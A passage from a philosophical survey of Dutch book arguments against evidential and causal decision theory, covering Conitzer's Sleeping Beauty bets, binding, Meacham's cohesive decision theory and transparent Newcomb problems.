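John loses $1.09 on average, but in some runs he sees no red light and loses nothing. An earlier paper, *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015), constructs a case in which an evidential agent loses every time. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that someone would accept one at a time even though together they guarantee a loss.

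*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) contains a simpler example of what goes wrong. On each waking, Beauty chooses Left, which pays 5 if the coin landed heads, or Right, which pays 2 if it landed tails. Always choosing Left earns 2.5 per run on average. Always choosing Right earns only 2, because it pays twice but only in half the runs. A thirder who follows EDT gives tails a credence of 2/3, and supposes that if she chooses Right now, she does so on both tails days:

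V(Left) = 1/3 × 5 ≈ 1.67

V(Right) = 2/3 × (2 + 2) ≈ 2.67

So she chooses Right. She has counted the second tails waking twice, once in her credence and once in the payoff. John makes the same kind of mistake if he counts his red lights one by one, because he gives extra weight to a run with two red lights and then evaluates the whole run at each light.

A halfer who follows EDT avoids counting the extra waking twice, because she gives tails a credence of only 1/2. A thirder who follows CDT also counts it once, because she ignores what she does on the other day. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, argued on such grounds that causal decision theorists should favour the thirders' approach and evidential decision theorists the halfers'.

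Conitzer's example breaks this neat pairing. Beauty now wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, without remembering Monday when Tuesday comes. One fair coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. Before the experiment, a bookmaker sells her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin lands "grey". Then, whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers one that costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin landed "opposite". If she accepts everything, she ends up as follows:

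| | Second coin lands "grey" | Second coin lands "opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | +22 | −20 |
| Second bet | −24, once | +9, twice |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

She should accept the first bet under either theory, since it gains 1 on average. Now suppose she wakes in a white room. Three of the four equally likely sequences include a white room, each exactly once, and two of those three have "opposite". Halfers and thirders should therefore agree that her credence in "opposite" is 2/3. The causal value of the second bet is 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2, so a causal theorist refuses it.

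An evidential theorist thinks that if she accepts in the white room, she also accepts in the black one. She therefore values the bet at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4 and accepts it. She reasons the same way in the black room, and loses 2 however the coins land. Before the experiment, she would have valued always accepting the second bet at 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3.

Conitzer traces the mistake to a biased selection of sequences. When Beauty wakes in a white room, she considers what she would do in black rooms, but only in sequences that also contain a white room. The black-room bet wins in those sequences. It would lose only in the sequence with a black room on Monday and a grey one on Tuesday, which she has just ruled out by seeing a white room.

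Conitzer thinks it would be unreasonable for Beauty to deny that her choice in a white room is evidence of what she does in a black one. If we see someone being kind to a person on her left, we also expect her to be kind to people on her right. We can also stipulate that a brain scan has shown Beauty that the colour of the room has no influence on how she decides. The two choices don't have to be perfectly correlated. With Conitzer's payoffs, accepting in one room only has to raise the probability that she accepts in the other by just over a third.

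The bookmaker doesn't cheat. He could undergo the same experiment, with the same memory loss, and still know which bet to offer just by seeing the colour of the room. Beauty can know his whole strategy in advance and still accept his bets. Mary's predictor, by contrast, knew the results of the games.

### Two people instead of two days

Isaacs and Levinstein don't regard memory loss as a failure of rationality. For readers who do, and who may therefore think John's case is an unfair test of a theory of rational choice, they suggest giving him a twin, with both twins sure that they will make the same choices. We might add that one twin sees the first light and the other sees the second, and that neither knows which he is. If the first sees red and pays, the second will see red too. The table of 1,000 runs then applies unchanged, and the figures for each twin who sees red are still 0.90 and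 0.867.

Conitzer's case requires even fewer assumptions, because neither agent forgets anything or is unsure of her place in the world. He replaces the white and black rooms with two people, White and Black, who share a bank account and are psychological twins. With probability 1/4 only White wakes, with probability 1/4 only Black wakes, and otherwise both wake, in separate rooms. When White wakes, she knows who and when she is, and ordinary conditioning on being awake gives her a credence of 2/3 that Black is awake too. She supposes that Black will choose as she does, calculates the same value of 4, and accepts, but the shared account loses 2 every time.

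Conitzer admits that a sure loss shared between two people is less clearly a sign of irrationality, since two rational people in the Prisoner's Dilemma can reach a result that both like less than another available result. But White and Black, unlike the two prisoners, want exactly the same thing. He also limits his conclusion to cases where an agent's choice is evidence about similar choices, by herself or someone like her. The argument doesn't seem to apply when her choice is evidence about something else in her surroundings, such as a predictor's decision. He thinks an evidentialist might retreat to a version of EDT restricted to cases of this second kind, but he isn't sure that anyone can state one coherently.

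Causal theorists also face sure losses. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) constructs one for a generalised version of Sleeping Beauty, against the combination of views that escaped Conitzer's bets. Christopher Hitchcock had already found one for halfers who follow CDT, so there are Dutch books against both kinds of causal theorist. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a single choice in which an agent following CDT voluntarily accepts an expected loss, and then extend it to a Dutch book. Changing the account of self-locating belief does not always help causal theorists. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) proves, under certain assumptions, that in some simple problems no such account makes CDT agree with the plan that looks best in advance.

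## Can an evidential agent avoid the losses by planning ahead?

Before the first game, EDT ranks always backing the Yankees highest, so Mary and her critics agree about how she should bet. She loses money only because she values the bets differently once she hears an announcement. If her earlier ranking could decide her later bets, she would do as well as anyone who always backs the Yankees.

### Silence, binding and resolve

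An evidential agent might avoid the losses in three ways. She could pay the predictor to keep quiet, *bind* herself by fixing her later bets so that she can't change them, or just make a plan and keep to it.

| | What Mary needs | Her average per game |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for silence | a predictor willing to sell it | $0.70, less the fee |
| Bind herself | a way to take the later bets out of her hands | $0.70, less any cost of binding |
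| Keep to the plan | willingness to place a bet that she then values $1 below the other | $0.70 |

If Mary pays for silence, she still follows EDT in every game, but she knows less than if she binds herself, since binding lets her listen to every announcement without it affecting her bets. Wells imagines an agent who writes her decisions on a card, gives it to a proxy, and watches from behind glass as the proxy carries them out. According to Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, an agent who binds herself in effect turns her future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making its own decision.

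Keeping to a plan by willpower needs neither a predictor's cooperation nor a proxy, but Meacham (2010) argues in *Binding and Its Consequences* that willpower can't help someone who follows EDT or CDT at every step. She would have carried out a plan that agrees with her theory anyway, and she can carry out any other plan only by abandoning the theory. When Mary hears "you will lose", she values the Yankees bet at −$2 and the Red Sox bet at −$1, and having made a plan doesn't change either figure.

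### Eve and the infinite apple

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) gives the best-known defence of agents who cannot bind themselves. In one of its puzzles, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he finishes in a finite time. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden.

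In Meacham's version, the first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, and so on. Each piece is worth its size to Eve, and expulsion is worth −10. Suppose she is sure that taking one piece won't affect whether she takes any other. Then she is better off taking each piece, whatever she does about the rest. So she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing them all.

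Planning to stop after a million pieces doesn't help her. When Satan offers the next piece, she has as good a reason to take it as she had for the others. If she could bind herself to stop there, she would get almost the whole apple and stay in the Garden.

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve has made no mistake. They reject any standard of rationality that applies to a whole sequence of choices rather than to each choice in it, because people only ever face one decision at a time. In their view, agents like Eve are punished "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

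They also imagine that a different adviser decides for Eve about each piece, without influencing the other advisers. An evidential adviser who thinks the others are like him might refuse his piece, because his refusal is evidence that they will refuse theirs. As causal theorists, they reject this reasoning, but it suggests a way for Mary to keep to her plan.

So far, Mary has valued each bet by its payoff in that game alone. Suppose that backing the Yankees now also raises her estimate of the probability that she will back them later. Backing them costs her $1 in the present game, but each later game in which she backs them instead of the Red Sox is worth $1.40 more to her. With 99 games to go, EDT recommends backing the Yankees now if doing so raises her probability of backing them in each later game by just 0.8 percentage points.

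However, this doesn't work if Mary knows how long the series is and is certain that she will always follow EDT. In the 100th and last game there are no later bets to consider, so she will back the Red Sox whatever she did before. Her bet in the 99th game is therefore no evidence about her bet in the 100th, so she will back the Red Sox in the 99th too. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first game, so under these conditions she still needs some way to bind herself.

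### Does the inability to bind excuse the losses?

Meacham calls the general defence the *Binding Principle*: if a decision theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, that result doesn't count against the theory. (The principle needs an exception for rules that themselves refer to binding. A rule that said to maximise expected utility if you can bind yourself and minimise it if you can't would be absurd, even though it gives bad advice only to people who can't.)

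Arntzenius helped to write this defence and later designed the betting series, but the two are in tension. If Mary can bind herself, she will back the Yankees, so by the Binding Principle her losses don't count against EDT. The same holds for an evidential agent who looks into transparent boxes. But if a predictor forecast a causal agent's choice before the agent was born, binding himself can't cause the million to be there, so he still takes both boxes and ends up poor. As Meacham points out, the Binding Principle therefore removes the best counterexamples to the argument from riches but leaves the argument against CDT in place.

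Wells rejects the principle. In his coin-toss case, Eva pays to avoid seeing the light, while Casey looks and ends up richer. Neither can bind themselves, so he thinks this inability can't explain why Eva does worse. An evidentialist might reply that the same inability can hurt one person more than another, just as not having a walking stick hurts only someone with a limp. But Eva needs to bind herself only because of what EDT would recommend once she saw the light, so this reply still traces her loss to her theory. Wells's objection is less effective in the betting series, where a causal bettor who knows himself would also benefit from being able to bind himself.

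Meacham's objection applies to both cases. An agent who can bind herself faces a different decision problem. Even if Mary would do well if she could bind herself, that doesn't make EDT's advice in her actual situation any better.

He compares this with a defence of CDT in Death in Damascus. If the man could choose a city by tossing a coin that Death couldn't predict, he would have a 50% chance of survival, and CDT's advice would no longer be unstable. But he may have no such coin. Being omniscient would also help him, but nobody thinks this excuses a decision theory for giving bad advice to people who aren't omniscient.

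Meacham accepts a weaker principle, which Wells adopts: if *no* decision theory can avoid a bad result without binding, the result doesn't count against any particular theory. This doesn't excuse EDT in Wells's case, because CDT avoids the loss there without binding. It also doesn't excuse EDT in the betting series if some general theory would have Mary back the Yankees after either announcement, and Meacham constructs such a theory.

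### Acting on the plan one would have chosen

His *cohesive decision theory* tells an agent to do what she would have wanted to bind herself to do at the start. It evaluates whole strategies. A strategy S specifies what she would do in every decision she might face, depending on what she believes, what she wants and which options she has at the time. Let P₀ be her initial credences, u₀ her initial utilities, and w a complete way the world might be. In the evidential version, the value of a strategy is

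$$C(S) = \sum_{w} P_0(w \mid S)\, u_0(w)$$

She finds the strategy with the highest value, and then does whatever it prescribes for her present situation.

An agent in the betting series has only two strategies to compare, always backing the Yankees and always backing the Red Sox. Meacham stipulates that nobody may bet if their dispositions would leave the predictor unable to make a true announcement, which excludes anyone whose choice of team depends on the announcement. EDT values the first strategy at $0.70 a game and the second at −$0.70, the same values it gave the two bets before any announcement.

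Suppose that Mary hears "you will lose" and is certain that she will lose whichever team she backs. Under EDT, she would use this new certainty to compare the two bets, but under cohesive decision theory she follows the strategy that was best before the announcement. That strategy was to back the Yankees whichever announcement she heard, so she backs them and loses $2.

She rarely has to do this. If she always bets on the Yankees, she hears those words before only 10 games in 100, and she finishes the 100 games $70 ahead.

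It might look as though she has simply stopped paying attention to evidence. But suppose that she hears from the ordinary tipster instead:

| Strategy | Average per game with the tipster |
|---|---|
| Always back the Yankees | $0.70 |
| Always back the Red Sox | −$0.70 |
| Back the team he names | $1.10 |
| Back the other team | −$1.10 |

She follows his tips because that is the best strategy here. A strategy can take account of anything she learns. New information affects which of the strategy's instructions applies, but not how she ranks the strategies.

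Cohesive Mary also avoids the losses in the other cases, because in each one the plan that avoids the loss looked better at the start. She would take Wells's box for free even after seeing the light. In John's place, she would keep her dollar when she saw a red light, and she would refuse the second bet from Conitzer's bookmaker. She would also take one box in Newcomb's problem, so she doesn't give up the million. Isaacs and Levinstein add that she does this because it fits a plan she would have made before the prediction, not because one-boxing is good news.

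Mary doesn't need to have made this plan. Philosophers such as Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen have proposed theories on which an agent's earlier plans or commitments can give her reasons for what she does later, but cohesive decision theory doesn't depend on earlier commitments, foresight or willpower. If Mary came upon the betting series by accident and heard "you will lose" before she had thought about it, the theory would still recommend betting on the Yankees.

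Meacham prefers to take the agent's "initial" credences to be those she ought to have with no evidence, because he thinks it would be arbitrary to use the ones she happened to have first in life. A strategy chosen with these credences can still cover what to do if she learns that the Yankees win 90% of their games. He also gives a version that uses her current utilities and her current estimate of what her initial credences were, so that if her tastes have changed, she doesn't have to keep serving the old ones.

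Causal theorists have tried planning too. Meacham's theory has a causal version, and Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, proposes another in response to a sequence of choices that Jack Spencer used to argue against CDT. Rothfus attributes the problem in that case to a mismatch in how causal theorists value present and future acts.

Evaluating plans can create problems of its own, as Schwarz shows with a two-door case. The left door leads to a box containing $7. The right door leads to a black box and a white box, and you may take one. A psychologist has worked out which you would take and put $10 in it, leaving the other empty.

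Suppose a causal theorist has no idea which of the two boxes she would take. She then gives each box an even chance of holding the $10, so she values "right door, black box" and "right door, white box" at $5 each, and her best plan is the left door, for $7. But if the psychologist is right, the $10 is in whichever box she would take, so she would do better to go through the right door and then choose. An evidential planner avoids this problem because, *given* that she plans to take the black box, the money is in it.

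### Walking away from sure money

The evidential version of cohesive decision theory has a problem when the boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor is perfect and the amounts are the same as in Newcomb's problem, so the agent sees either $1,000,000 or nothing in the first box, and $1,000 in the second. Meacham assumes that if either forecast would come true, the predictor leaves the first box empty.

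| Her strategy | Result |
|---|---|
| Take one box whatever she sees | she finds it full and gets $1,000,000 |
| Take both whatever she sees | she finds the first box empty and gets $1,000 |
| Take one if it is full, both if it is empty | she finds the first box empty and gets $1,000 |
| Take both if the first is full, one if it is empty | no forecast would be correct, so she may not play |

To get the million, an agent has to be willing to leave the $1,000 behind even if she finds the first box empty. If she plans to take only the first box when it is full but both boxes when it is empty, the predictor can leave it empty and correctly forecast that she will take both.

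With a perfect predictor, an agent who always takes one box never finds it empty. If the predictor is right only 99% of the time, always taking one box still averages $990,000 per round, compared with $11,000 for always taking both, so cohesive decision theory recommends taking one. But in about one round in a hundred, she will see that the box is empty, and following the theory will mean taking it anyway and leaving the $1,000.

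Defenders can say that this is a drawback of a strategy that makes her rich, just as someone may be glad to have bought insurance that she turned out not to need. Some people also find the recommendation natural. Schwarz reports that when he taught Newcomb's problem, many of his one-boxing students agreed that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both boxes are transparent. They argued that committing to one-boxing makes it likely that the million is there.

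He thinks their argument is most convincing if the agent knows about the problem before the predictor makes its forecast. Everyone agrees that she should commit then if she can. But it doesn't follow that someone who hasn't committed should leave the $1,000 once she sees that the other box is empty.

Meacham considers the complaint that, to be reasonable, she should act on her current credences, not her initial ones. He replies that this begs the question if "reasonable" means what standard decision theory recommends, and that if it means what cohesive decision theory recommends, leaving the money is reasonable given what she now believes. He says a decision theory is justified by how well its recommendations match our intuitions. But by that standard the empty box is evidence against his theory, and he accepts that such results are counterintuitive.

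Leaving the $1,000 is harder to defend than backing the Yankees after "you will lose". The Yankees still win nine games in ten whatever Mary does, so even someone who has never heard of cohesive decision theory may think she should back them. In the empty-box case, no uncertainty remains that could make leaving the money a good idea, and an agent following either EDT or CDT would take it.

Similar disagreements surround updateless decision theory, which also judges an agent's policy from a standpoint that precedes her evidence. *Coherent care*, an online essay, argues for this approach and against what it calls "naively updateful" views. Schmied suggests in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* that theories of this kind, developed on the online forum LessWrong, are really about which commitments to make. If so, they don't compete with EDT and CDT, which are about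 what to choose now. Mary could accept a theory of commitments, but if she heard an announcement before committing to anything, she would still have to decide what to do.

### Should a theory recommend itself?

At the start of the betting series, EDT ranks another way of betting above the one its followers will use. Meacham calls a rule *self-recommending*, from a given point of view, if what its followers would do is among the strategies the rule ranks highest, so EDT is not self-recommending from that point of view. Skyrms raised the general issue in 1982. Choosing a decision rule for a whole sequence of problems is itself a decision, so we can ask what each rule recommends for that choice.

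This isn't always a fault. Meacham describes three kinds of case where we shouldn't expect a rule to recommend itself:

- *The agent will lose information.* Someone knows that a coin landed heads but will have forgotten by the time she can bet on it. She would rather be someone who always bets on heads than someone who follows EDT with worse information.
- *Her values will change.* Someone who cares about other people's happiness expects to care only about money later on. She would rather her later self didn't pursue what it will then want.
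- *She may not follow the rule.* An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. EDT tells her to stay at home, even though it ranks going and staying sober higher.

(Cohesive decision theory handles the alcoholic badly. It ranks strategies as though she were sure to follow them, so it tells her to go to the bar even though she will probably drink.)

None of these exceptions applies to Mary. She learns by conditioning, she wants the same thing throughout, and she is sure she will follow EDT. Wells adds an exception for infinite sequences of choices like Eve's, but Mary's sequence is finite. He considers EDT's failure in his own cases anomalous for the same reasons.

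CDT also fails the test in an ordinary finite case. Suppose a causal agent knows that the predictor will study her tonight and that she will face Newcomb's boxes tomorrow. This afternoon, CDT ranks being a one-boxer above being a two-boxer, because being a one-boxer would cause the predictor to put the million in the box. But tomorrow she will take both boxes. She won't have forgotten anything relevant or changed her values, and she doesn't expect to stop following CDT.

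So if a theory must always recommend itself, both EDT and CDT are wrong. Meacham instead counts a theory's failure to recommend itself as a disadvantage, which the theory's other advantages might outweigh.

Newcomb's predictor rewards people for what they are going to do, so a causal theorist can say that wanting to be a one-boxer doesn't show that one-boxers choose well. An evidentialist can give the same defence for the transparent boxes, but not for the betting series, because nobody rewards Yankees backers there. They are richer than Mary only because they placed better bets.
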